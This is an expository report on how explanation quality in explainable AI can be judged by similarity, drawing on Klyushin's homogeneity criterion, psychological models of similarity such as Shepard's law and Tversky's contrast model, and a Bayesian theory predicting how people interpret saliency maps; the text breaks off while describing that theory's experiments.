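# Statistical Similarity as a Measure of Explanation Quality in Explainable AI

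## What explanation quality means and where similarity enters

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why a model produced a given output. It is needed because many current models, especially deep neural networks, have millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation but have found it harder to say when one is better than another. Some methods judge this by similarity between the objects a model classifies, between one explanation and another, or between an explanation and the one a person would have given.

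Two of these answers are formal enough to compare. Dmitriy Klyushin, in *New Formalism for Statistical Similarity Based XAI* (2023), judges a model's results by whether objects in the same class are statistically alike. Yang, Folke and Shafto start from psychology and predict what a person will infer from an explanation by comparing it with the person's own explanation.

### Kinds of explanation

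Klyushin's application is breast cancer diagnosis, and a simplified case like it can introduce the terms. Suppose an expert knows that cancer changes how chromatin, the material that carries DNA, is arranged in the nuclei of cells lining the cheek. A doctor scrapes cells from a patient's cheek, photographs dozens of nuclei and gives the pictures to a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "cancer" and "healthy". The classifier returns "cancer", and the patient asks why.

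One possible reply is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output, such as 0.7 for the area of the nuclei and 0.2 for their optical density. If the features are the pixels of a photograph, the attribution is a saliency map, a heat map of each pixel's importance laid over the picture. The doctor could instead give an example-based explanation by showing the patient photographs from an earlier case that the classifier treats as similar, and the diagnosis in that case. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had the nuclei been a tenth smaller, the answer would have been healthy".

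*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations. It groups counterfactuals with typical examples because both are the same kind of object as the input. It adds explanations by higher-level concepts, explanations in ordinary language, and surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the complicated model being explained.

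### What the word "explainable" applies to

The patient, the doctor and the programmer who built the classifier may each want a different explanation of a diagnosis. Klyushin, following an earlier survey, applies "explainable" to the data, the results or the algorithm. Explaining the data means saying why these measurements should bear on the diagnosis and showing that their selection was unbiased. For example, if every photograph from a cancer patient carried a label that the others lacked, a classifier could separate the two groups by the label alone. Explaining the results means saying what the features behind them mean, which is difficult when the algorithm has picked features with no biological meaning. For a neural network, explaining the algorithm means describing its architecture. Klyushin uses "explainable model" to refer to the algorithm and the data together, because an algorithm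 tuned to one type of data is of little use without that data.

According to Klyushin, the developer needs all of it. The doctor has to understand the data, down to the reagent, the lighting and the resolution of the microscope, and can check the results by sending the patient for other examinations. The patient needs the results. Klyushin argues that neither the doctor nor the patient needs to know how many layers a network has, just as a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't need to know its mechanics.

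This seems right about layers but is less convincing as a general rule. Klyushin accepts a record of high accuracy in place of an understanding of the algorithm, and the labelled photographs show how such a record can mislead, since accuracy would stay high as long as the labels stayed in the pictures. He does ask for a check on the data, but to know which flaws matter, somebody has to learn something about the algorithm, namely which parts of the photograph affect its output.

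Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose papers Klyushin discusses, distinguishes explainable AI, which approximates a black box with a simpler model that people can follow, from interpretable machine learning, which starts with an understandable model and makes it accurate. Where errors have serious consequences, as in medicine, she argues for avoiding the difficulty by building an interpretable model instead of a black box. Whether this is practical depends largely on how much accuracy is lost. Dembinsky and colleagues relay the advice to train an interpretable model on the same data, compare the two, and prefer the interpretable one if it does about as well.

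Which models count as interpretable is also disputed. One well-known survey classes linear regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods as needing no further explanation, unlike random forests and neural networks. Klyushin objects that this ranking makes sense only to a developer. His compromise with Rudin is that one can test the output of a black box against outside criteria without opening it, and test a transparent model against the same criteria.

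### Standards of quality

People who agree on what needs explaining can still mean different things by "a good explanation." The most common standard is faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity: the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A popular test is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. This test can fail when features are redundant. If the area and perimeter of a nucleus carry nearly the same information, deleting the area may not change the output, even though the classifier was using it. People seldom have an independent answer to check an explanation against, because that would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, and they wanted an explanation because they lacked that knowledge.

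Stability is a separate property, which Dembinsky and colleagues split into continuity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, and consistency, meaning that repeated runs give the same explanation. Stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that returned the same heat map for every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless.

A third standard, plausibility, is agreement with what people expect. It can differ from faithfulness, as Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate with a picture of a bird. Suppose the classifier correctly answers "bird" and the saliency map highlights the bird. Either the model uses the bird and the map is faithful, or the model uses the background and the map is wrong as well, so that two errors produce a reassuring image. If the map highlights the background instead, either the model uses the background and the map is faithful, or the model uses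 the bird and the map is wrong. Someone who judges by the map's appearance alone reaches a correct conclusion in only the first of these four cases. The second case is dangerous because it strengthens trust in a bad model.

The last standard is whether a person who has seen the explanation can predict what the model will do. Yang, Folke and Shafto measure this as the probability that the person's prediction matches the model's output. They also call it fidelity, so this report uses "user fidelity" to distinguish it from faithfulness. Measuring it requires an experiment with people, and asking them whether they find an explanation convincing is a poor substitute. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by van der Waa and colleagues in which people trusted predictions more readily when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation carefully.

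There is no agreed definition of explanation quality. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362, each of which proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. They excluded measures that depend on human subjects, such as user fidelity. They sorted the remaining measures into 41 groups under seven desiderata: faithfulness, plausibility, continuity, consistency, brevity, coverage and efficiency. Eighteen groups address faithfulness directly, three more address it in part, and twelve address plausibility. Half of the groups are based on five or fewer references, and eight are based on only one.

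These counts show where researchers have put their effort, not which metrics work. The review acknowledges that it contains no experiments comparing metrics. It also reports that few metrics come with a threshold above which an explanation counts as good, and that there is no agreed way to combine several scores into one. In the meantime, it recommends using several complementary metrics, comparing their scores with those of a random or naive baseline, and prioritizing faithfulness when in doubt.

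### Three places for similarity

A little notation helps to locate similarity among these standards. Write *x* for an input, *f*(*x*) for the model's output, *e*(*x*) for the explanation and *h*(*x*) for the explanation a person would have given. Let *s* be some function that returns a high number for things that are alike. Similarity can then enter as

- *s*(*x*, *x′*), between two inputs;
- *s*(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x′*)), between two explanations;
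- *s*(*e*(*x*), *h*(*x*)), between an explanation and a person's own.

An example-based explanation relies on similarity between inputs when it offers an earlier patient as a reason for the current patient's diagnosis. A counterfactual does too, because the changed input should stay close to the original. Klyushin's criterion also uses similarity between inputs, but each input is a whole collection of measurements. Stability concerns similarity between explanations. Continuity involves both kinds of similarity, since it means that *e*(*x*) and *e*(*x′*) are close whenever *x* and *x′* are. One can also compare how two methods explain the model's output for the same input, and their explanations sometimes conflict.

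Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory is based on comparing an explanation with a person's own. The same comparison underlies a very common kind of test, in which researchers ask people to mark the important part of an image and score a saliency map by its overlap with the marks. Dembinsky and colleagues are wary of this practice because the model and the annotators may rely on different parts of the image. When they do, an accurate map gets a low score, while a map that always highlights the centre can score well.

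None of the three expressions includes the output *f*(*x*). Unless the similarity function itself uses the model's internal workings, an explanation can score highly and still misdescribe the model completely. Any link to faithfulness therefore needs separate argument or evidence. The evaluation can also be circular, because many methods for generating counterfactuals search for one that is close to the original input. A high closeness score is not independent evidence that such a counterfactual is good.

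### Samples, distributions and the compactness postulate

So far *s* has been left unspecified. The usual choice represents each object as a point in space, given by a list of numbers called its feature vector, and counts two objects as similar when their points are close. Klyushin objects that a single point often can't represent a patient. The scrape yields tens of cells, each with its own nuclear area, in no particular order. These measurements are a sample from a distribution, which describes how common each nuclear area is among all such cells.

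Averaging each patient's measurements to get back to single points loses information about their distribution. For example, two patients' nuclei can have the same average area even if the first patient's are all nearly equal in size and the second's range from tiny to huge. A two-sample test uses all the measurements to check whether two samples differ by more than chance would allow if both came from the same distribution. Samples from the same distribution are called homogeneous. With few cells, a test may miss a real difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence of homogeneity.

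Klyushin proposes homogeneity as a replacement for an older assumption, the compactness postulate. As he states it, objects of one class usually lie closer to each other in feature space than to objects of other classes. Duin and Pękalska, in *The Science of Pattern Recognition. Achievements and Perspectives*, give a weaker version, in which a small change in an object should cause only a small change in its representation and should not move the object into another class. The site 37steps gives the example that a slightly modified chair does not become a table. The weaker version can hold when Klyushin's does not. If cancer patients formed two separate clusters with healthy people in between, a small change in a patient could still leave them in the same class, although many patients would lie closer to healthy people than to patients in the other cluster. A nearest-neighbour classifier,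 which gives a new object the class of the closest known one, needs only the weaker version and enough examples.

Klyushin credits the postulate to "Averyanov and Braverman", but "Averyanov" is probably a slip for Arkad'ev. The source he cites, Mottl, Seredin and Krasotkina's *Compactness Hypothesis, Potential Functions, and Rectifying Linear Space in Machine Learning*, attributes the idea to Emmanuil Braverman. Its references include a book by Arkad'ev and Braverman but nothing by an Averyanov. The Institute of Control Sciences' biographical page, *Emmanuil M. Braverman*, also names Braverman as the author and dates the heated discussions of the hypothesis to 1961 and 1962. His supervisor, Aizerman, soon used the term in print. *Automatic control learning systems* (Aizerman, 1963) reported good experimental results for two learning algorithms based on the hypothesis. A. G. Arkad'ev wrote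 several books on pattern recognition with Braverman from 1964 onwards, and Duin and Pękalska cite one of these for the principle. So the hypothesis is Braverman's, although the names usually given are Arkad'ev and Braverman.

Duin and Pękalska also use Satosi Watanabe's Ugly Duckling Theorem to explain why learning from examples needs an assumption of this kind. Their reason applies to every similarity measure. If nuclei are described by two yes-or-no properties, large and dark, there are four kinds of nucleus and sixteen possible groupings of those kinds, counting every logical combination of the properties as a grouping. Any two different kinds appear together in exactly four of the sixteen, whether they share a property, like large dark and large pale nuclei, or share none, like large dark and small pale ones. With every combination weighted equally, all pairs are equally similar, and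 nothing can be learned about new cases from examples. Somebody has to decide that some properties count for more than others, or find a way to recover the weights that people already use.

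## How psychologists model similarity

Psychologists try to recover the weights that people already use. They record which things people confuse, or ask how alike two things are, and work backwards to a space whose distances account for the answers. Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, proposed that one curve links these distances to behaviour for any set of stimuli. If someone has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability that they give it to another is roughly

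*g*(*d*) = exp(−*kd*),

where *d* is the psychological distance between the two and *k* is a positive constant that sets how fast the curve falls. With *k* = 0.69, *g* is 1 at distance zero, about 0.5 at distance one, 0.25 at two and 0.125 at three, so each further unit halves it. A person who always refuses a berry that once made them ill would refuse a berry one unit away half the time, and one three units away an eighth of the time. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, claims the exponential only as a good approximation. Yang, Folke and Shafto later apply the law to saliency maps.

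The distance *d* is mental rather than physical. Equal steps in the wavelength of light, for example, don't look equally large. *The probabilistic and dynamic nature of perception in human generalization behavior* criticizes researchers for often treating mental and physical distance as the same, although mental representations differ between people and change within one person over time.

### Recovering distances from behaviour

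In a typical experiment, people learn a separate response for each of a small set of items and sometimes give the wrong one. Write *P*(*b*|*a*) for the probability that item *a* draws the response that belongs to *b*. Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, give the measure that Shepard computes from these errors:

*G*(*a*, *b*) = √[ *P*(*a*|*b*) *P*(*b*|*a*) / ( *P*(*a*|*a*) *P*(*b*|*b*) ) ].

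Suppose people identify each of two tones correctly 80% of the time, mistake the first for the second 5% of the time, and mistake the second for the first 20% of the time. Then *G* = √(0.01/0.64) = 0.125, which corresponds to a distance of three units on the curve above.

That last step assumes the law, so a test of the law has to get the distances another way. Shepard used non-metric multidimensional scaling, which needs only the order of the similarities. The procedure ranks all pairs from most to least similar and places the items as points in a space of a few dimensions. It then moves the points until the order of the pairs from closest to farthest matches the similarity ranking as closely as possible. A number called stress measures the remaining mismatch, and researchers usually add dimensions until it is acceptably low. The method assumes that similarity falls with distance, but not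 whether it follows a straight line, an exponential or some other curve. Plotting *G* against the recovered distances shows the shape of that curve.

Shepard found exponential curves for geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, with the colour data coming from pigeons as well as people. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* (Cheng, 2000) found exponential curves in bees that had learned where to look for a reward relative to a landmark. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

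The exponential law does not cover every kind of confusion. Chater and Vitányi point to many identification experiments in which confusions follow a Gaussian curve, exp(−*d*²), which is nearly flat close to zero and then drops much faster than the exponential. They suggest, plausibly, that the Gaussian appears when people can barely tell the stimuli apart, and the exponential when they can tell them apart easily.

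The data also bear on how differences along several dimensions combine. The general formula is the Minkowski distance,

*d*(*a*, *b*) = ( Σ |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ|ʳ )^(1/*r*),

where *a*ₖ is the position of *a* on dimension *k*. If two stimuli differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another, the distance is 5 with *r* = 2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and 7 with *r* = 1, the "city-block" distance. Which value fits depends on the stimuli. According to reading notes on Shepard's paper, *Universal law of generalization (1)* (2024), the Euclidean distance suits attributes that people perceive as a whole, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour, while the city-block distance suits attributes they can attend to separately, such as size and orientation.

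### Consequential regions

Shepard explains the curve by imagining an animal that has just found an edible plant. Other plants of the same natural kind are edible too. The kind fills a "consequential region" of psychological space, which contains the known plant but has an unknown position, size and shape. The animal has to judge how likely a second plant is to lie in the same region.

On a single dimension the calculation is short. Let the region be an interval of length *L*, with every position that covers the first plant equally likely. The share of those positions that also covers a plant at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if *d* is greater than *L*. With *L* = 10 and *d* = 3, the share is 0.7. Since the animal doesn't know *L*, it averages over the possible lengths:

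*g*(*d*) = ∫ *p*(*L*) (1 − *d*/*L*) d*L*, for *L* from *d* to infinity.

Each length contributes a straight line that falls to zero and stays there. The lines for short intervals reach zero first, so the average is steepest near *d* = 0 and flattens later. An exact exponential requires a particular *p*(*L*). Suppose that before finding the plant, the animal assigns lengths the probability density exp(−*L*/μ)/μ, the maximum-entropy choice when only the average length, μ, is assumed. Long intervals are more likely than short ones to cover any given point, so finding the plant multiplies the density by *L* and, after rescaling, turns it into *L* exp(−*L*/μ)/μ². The integral is then exp(−*d*/μ), which is Shepard's law with *k* = 1/μ.

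Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that any reasonable choice of probabilities gives an approximately exponential curve. The qualifier "reasonable" is necessary because the curve would be a straight line if every region had the same known length. The derivation also assumes a space in which natural kinds are not systematically stretched or squeezed in any direction, a property that Shepard and Kannappan attribute to natural selection.

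The exponential describes generalization from one example. Shepard and Kannappan simulated further learning with a small neural network whose 20 input units stood for 20 stimuli arranged in a row. After training on one stimulus, the network's response fell exponentially on both sides of it. When they later presented a neighbouring stimulus without reward, the response dropped sharply at the boundary between the two.

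Chater and Vitányi object that the derivation concerns generalization, while most of the data concern confusion. Someone who confuses two tones has failed to identify them correctly, but an animal that tries a new plant may see that it is new and still infer that it is edible. They call the second problem "generalization proper" and consider it much harder. If they are right, the success of the exponential for confusions supports the theory of consequential regions only indirectly.

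### Tversky's case against distance

Ten years before Shepard's paper, Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that similarity often doesn't behave like a distance. A distance must satisfy three axioms. Minimality requires everything to be at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else. Symmetry requires the distance from *a* to *b* to equal the distance from *b* to *a*. The triangle inequality requires the direct distance from *a* to *c* to be no longer than the route through *b*.

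Symmetry is the assumption least supported by the evidence. Tversky gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders and asked how similar the first country was to the second. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. For example, students rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Morse code shows a similar pattern. In an earlier experiment by Rothkopf, 598 people heard two signals and said whether they were the same. Tversky compared the two orders for 555 pairs of signals with different lengths. People said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336 of these pairs, and more often when the longer one came first in 181. The average difference was only 3.3 percentage points, and Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts.

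His evidence against the other axioms is weaker. He argues against minimality by noting that people recognize some identical pairs as identical more often than others. His example against the triangle inequality is that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He grants that such cases don't refute the inequality, because refuting it would require adding distances, which a ranking of similarities doesn't allow.

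Shepard's measure *G* removes two of these problems before scaling begins. It multiplies the errors in the two directions together, so *G*(*a*, *b*) always equals *G*(*b*, *a*), and it gives every item a similarity of 1 to itself. A good fit to *G* therefore isn't evidence that people's judgements are symmetric. Chater and Vitányi attribute the asymmetries to memory, which quickly loses the details of complex things. That might explain why people misremember a wobbly street plan as a neat one, but it doesn't obviously explain the ratings of countries.

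### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative treats objects as sets of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ *w*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α *w*(*A* − *B*) − β *w*(*B* − *A*).

Here *w* measures the salience of a set of features. The first term covers the features that the objects share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The constants θ, α and β are nonnegative and depend on the task. When people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, Tversky expects them to focus on *a*, which makes α larger than β.

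For example, if each straight stroke in a block letter counts as one feature, E has four features and F has three, all of which E shares. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.2. Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested this predicted asymmetry by flashing pairs of letters at 32 people, who judged whether the second matched the first. One letter in each pair was the standard, which the participants knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all the strokes of the other letter, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained all the strokes of the standard.

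In this model, people can also judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. This can happen with a well-known pair if people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive features when they judge difference. In Tversky's data, 67% of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair.

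The features people use to judge similarity depend on what other options are present. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. In his account, people group the countries and give more weight to the features that define the groups. When Norway is present, they group it with Sweden as Scandinavian, and group Austria with Hungary.

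Much of this shift could have occurred because Sweden and Norway split the Scandinavian vote. Together they got 40%, not far below the 49% Sweden got as the only Scandinavian option. However, Tversky reports that the effect remained when people ranked all the options, where splitting shouldn't matter. In a separate experiment, people rated the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries. Their average ratings were higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent, presumably because sharing a continent matters little when every country on the list shares it. So a measure of similarity with fixed weights can be right for one set of objects and wrong for another.

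The difficulty with any feature model is finding the features. Tversky had one group of people list the features of 12 vehicles and another rate how similar the vehicles were. Together, the numbers of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he accounted for how many people had listed each feature.

### From shared features to hypotheses

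Other feature-based measures combine the same ingredients differently. The one associated with Steven Sloman and Lance Rips takes the form of a cosine. Write each object as a feature vector and compute

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √( Σ *a*ₖ² · Σ *b*ₖ² ).

For E and F, with 1 for each stroke present and 0 for each absent, the cosine is 3/√(4 × 3), or about 0.87. The numerator counts shared features, and the denominator stops objects with many features from looking similar to everything. Swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change the cosine, so it can't reproduce Tversky's asymmetries.

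Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths connected features to Shepard's theory in 2001, in a model that Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describe and test. It replaces regions of a space with hypotheses, which can be any sets of objects. If *x* has some property, the probability that *y* has it too is the total probability of all hypotheses that contain both:

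*P*(*y* ∈ *C* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*H* | *x*), over every *H* that contains *x* and *y*.

*C* is the true set of objects with the property. Bayes' rule makes *P*(*H* | *x*) proportional to the prior probability of *H* divided by |*H*|, the number of objects in *H*. Smaller hypotheses therefore get more weight, which is called the size principle. After *n* examples, the divisor is |*H*| to the power *n*.

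Suppose someone hears a foreign word applied to a Dalmatian. The word might mean "Dalmatian", which covers 10 animals in the neighbourhood, or "dog", which covers 100, and both meanings are equally likely beforehand. Each meaning is weighted by one over the number of animals it covers, giving 1/10 and 1/100, so the probability that the word also applies to a poodle is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the speaker applies the word to three Dalmatians, the probability falls to about 0.001, because three Dalmatians would be an unlikely sample if the word meant "dog". This reasoning assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the animals the word covers, which would be false if, for example, the speaker owned only Dalmatians and pointed to them whatever the word meant.

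The model has much in common with Tversky's. If each hypothesis is a feature whose salience is its prior divided by |*H*|, the formula is the salience of the features that *x* and *y* share, divided by the salience of all the features of *x*. This is a special case of Tversky's ratio model, a variant of his contrast model. It is also asymmetric, since generalizing from *y* to *x* would put the features of *y* in the denominator.

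Peterson and Griffiths tested the size principle by finding the feature weights that best predicted people's similarity ratings, then checking whether features with few members had larger weights. For 15 categories of words, the correlation between log size and log weight averaged −0.43. In another 17 sets it averaged −0.63, but many of those figures rest on very few features. For instance, the −1.00 for fish comes from two features, and a line always fits two points perfectly. The average was about −0.42 for five sets of photographs, with features from a neural network trained to recognize images. The direction is consistent, but the strength varies a lot between data sets, and Peterson and Griffiths found no explanation for this.

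### A test on photographs

Most evidence for Shepard's law came from small sets of simple stimuli, partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgements. Of these, 214,200 were existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. The other 390,819 were new and measured generalization directly. For these, 2,406 people in the United States judged how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so they could not rely on knowledge of biology.

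For each set of pictures and each question, the researchers turned the answers into similarities and used non-metric scaling to place the pictures in four dimensions. They then fitted an exponential, *a* exp(−*bd*) + *c*, to the similarities as a function of distance *d*, and compared it with a straight line, a quadratic with the same number of constants, and a flexible curve that could take almost any smooth shape. The table gives the share of variance each curve explained.

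| Question | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.854 | 0.858 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 0.575 | 0.441 | 0.563 | 0.581 |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 0.645 | 0.509 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Enzyme | Animals | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| Enzyme | Fruits | 0.320 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| Enzyme | Vegetables | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.209 |

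The flexible curve hardly improves on the exponential, which is good evidence that the exponential misses little. But the quadratic does nearly as well everywhere, and all the fitted quadratics have the shape Shepard's theory predicts, steep at first and then flatter (Marjieh and colleagues call this shape concave, though mathematicians would call it convex). So the data support the general shape of the curve much more firmly than the exponential formula. For the enzyme question, even the advantage over a straight line is only about two percentage points. The low figures in the bottom rows partly reflect noise, since random halves of the enzyme ratings for vegetables correlated at only 0.19.

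The curve also differs from exp(−*kd*) in having a constant *c*, which lets it level off above zero. For the enzyme question with vegetables, it levels off at about 0.38. This may be because people think any two vegetables have a fair chance of sharing an enzyme, but the conversion of ratings into probabilities probably contributes too, since it turns an average rating into a probability of one half.

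The two questions also gave different answers. Similarities from the ratings and from the enzyme question correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Some of the difference must be noise, but a rating of how alike two things look is at best a rough guide to what people will infer from one to the other. Marjieh and colleagues add that they tested only Americans and used only pictures and one invented property.

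### Other reasons for an exponential

Chater and Vitányi derive Shepard's universal law of generalization without a psychological space. They doubt that a bird, a line of Shakespeare or the plot of *Hamlet* can be represented as a point with a few coordinates, because such things have parts that are related to each other. Their distance uses *K*(*b*|*a*), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that turns a description of *a* into a description of *b*. A photograph and its negative differ in every pixel but are very close by this measure, since a short program can swap black and white. To make the distance symmetric, they add the lengths for both directions: *D*(*a*, *b*) = *K*(*b*|*a*) + *K*(*a*|*b*).

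The proof relies on a fact about codes. An efficient code gives common messages short code words, and a message with probability *P* gets one of about −log₂ *P* bits. One way to get from *a* to *b* is therefore to write down how the person responds to *a*, and then add the code word for the response *b*. The shortest program can't be longer than this, and for almost all responses it can't be much shorter. Hence *P*(*b*|*a*) is 2 to the power −*K*(*b*|*a*), up to a constant factor, and substituting this into Shepard's measure gives

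ln *G*(*a*, *b*) ≈ −(ln 2 / 2) *D*(*a*, *b*), up to an added constant.

This is an exponential law for almost all pairs of items, and it requires only that some computation could produce the person's response probabilities.

The result is very general, but it is hard to test. No algorithm can calculate *K* for every pair of objects, and the unknown constant could be larger than the differences between everyday things. The exponential also comes almost directly from measuring distance in bits, since a code length is the logarithm of a probability. Shepard's derivation of the exponential is more informative, because it depends on claims about natural kinds that could be false. But Chater and Vitányi's version, unlike his, predicts that the law should hold for stories and other things that don't fit into a space of a few dimensions.

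A more abstract argument appeals to invariance. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that many common probability distributions get their form from the changes of scale that leave them unaffected, and he presents the wider theory as a set of conjectures. Applied to generalization, the argument would be that the curve has to be exponential if adding the same amount to every distance multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor. It isn't obvious why psychological distance should have this property, since it has a natural zero where two things are identical. Gaussian confusions lack the property, so the argument can't explain why some experiments produce them and others produce exponential ones.

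## Predicting how people read an explanation from its similarity to their own

Shepard's law describes how a response learned for one thing carries over to another. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) uses it to predict what people will conclude from a saliency map, which shows the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph either "toaster" or "quill", and someone has to work out which from the map. In the theory, the person starts with a guess based on the photograph alone. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their guess towards the label with the closer match.

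### From a first guess to a prediction

The first guess is the prior, *P*(*c* | *x*), the probability a person gives to the classifier answering *c* for image *x* before they see any explanation. Yang and colleagues expect people to project their own beliefs onto the classifier, so that someone who sees a toaster will expect the answer "toaster". The formula would still apply if people guessed for another reason, because they measure the prior directly, as the share of people who choose *c* after seeing only the photograph.

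The likelihood, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), is the probability that the person would themselves have given the map *e* as the explanation for *c*. If *h*(*c*, *x*) is the map they would have drawn for that label, then

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp( −λ (1 − *s*(*e*, *h*(*c*, *x*))) ).

Here *s* is Sloman and Rips's cosine, with pixels as the features. The dissimilarity 1 − *s* takes the place of Shepard's psychological distance, and λ sets how fast the curve falls. It is the only number that has to be fitted. Bayes' rule then combines the two parts:

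*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) *P*(*c′* | *x*), where the sum runs over every available label *c′*.

Suppose 30% of people expect "quill" before they see the map. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the one people would draw for "quill" and 0.4 to the one they would draw for "toaster", and λ is 5. The likelihoods are 5 exp(−1), or 1.84, and 5 exp(−3), or 0.25. Their ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.3 to 0.7 by 7.4 gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, so the predicted share of people who answer "quill" after seeing the map is 0.76.

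With two labels the whole theory reduces to a sum. Write *P*₁ for the prior probability of the first label, *Q*₁ for its probability after the map, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two similarities. Then

ln( *Q*₁ / (1 − *Q*₁) ) = ln( *P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁) ) + λ (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so a map that resembles neither drawing (0.1 and 0.1) has no effect on it, and neither does a map that resembles both (0.9 and 0.9). This is questionable when the map resembles neither. Someone who sees that the classifier relied on an empty patch of wall might reasonably suspect a mistake and switch to the less obvious label. The formula can't represent that suspicion unless people's drawing for the less obvious label includes more of the wall.

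The sum also gives the prior a weight of exactly one, as Bayes' rule requires, but people might give their prior more or less weight. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, points out that researchers don't know how realistic Bayesian models of this kind are for people using explainable AI. A simple check would be to fit the weight on the prior along with λ, and to add a constant for general suspicion of the classifier. The theory predicts a weight of one and a constant of zero.

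### Bayesian teaching

The maps in the experiments came from Bayesian teaching, which chooses explanations by how likely they are to lead a learner to a target conclusion. For the maps, the learner was the classifier, a widely used image-recognition network called ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random masks, each a smooth pattern that leaves parts of a picture visible and blacks out the rest. They applied every mask to the photograph, recorded the probability ResNet-50 then gave the label, and averaged the masks, weighting each by its probability.

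Suppose ResNet-50 gives "quill" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 under four masks. A pixel visible only under the first two masks gets the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. A pixel visible only under the first and last gets 0.5, even though the probability also averages 0.5 when that pixel is hidden. Unimportant pixels therefore have values well above zero, which affects how one should compare such a map with a drawing.

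Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, report that this procedure for making saliency maps is mathematically equivalent to an existing method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations. Their contribution was to treat pixels and whole photographs as two sizes of teaching example. To explain a decision between "barn" and "flagpole", they also picked two training photographs of each, favouring sets that would lead a simulated learner, a modified ResNet-50, to the classifier's answer.

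The simulated learner stood in for a human reader. Its success with a set of examples predicted people's success when the classifier was right, but not when the classifier was wrong, which is when people most need help. The 2022 theory replaces the network with an explicit account of how a person reasons.

### The two experiments

The main experiment used 89 photographs, 30 that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. For each one, people chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given, the true label or a foil. The foil was the classifier's actual answer when it was wrong, and a class it easily confuses with the true one when it was right. One group saw only the photographs, and their choices supplied the prior. The other group also saw the saliency maps. Yang and colleagues tested 50 people in the first group and kept 41, excluding those who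 finished in under three minutes. They tested 59 in the second and kept 46, excluding those who finished in under five.

The drawings came from a second experiment, in which other people saw blurred copies of the same photographs and drew around the regions that mattered. One group drew for the true labels and another for the foils, and the average drawing for each label served as *h*(*c*, *x*). Exclusions were much heavier in this experiment. Of the 160 people who drew for the true labels, 95 were excluded, leaving 65, and of the 80 who drew for the foils, 8 were excluded, leaving 72.

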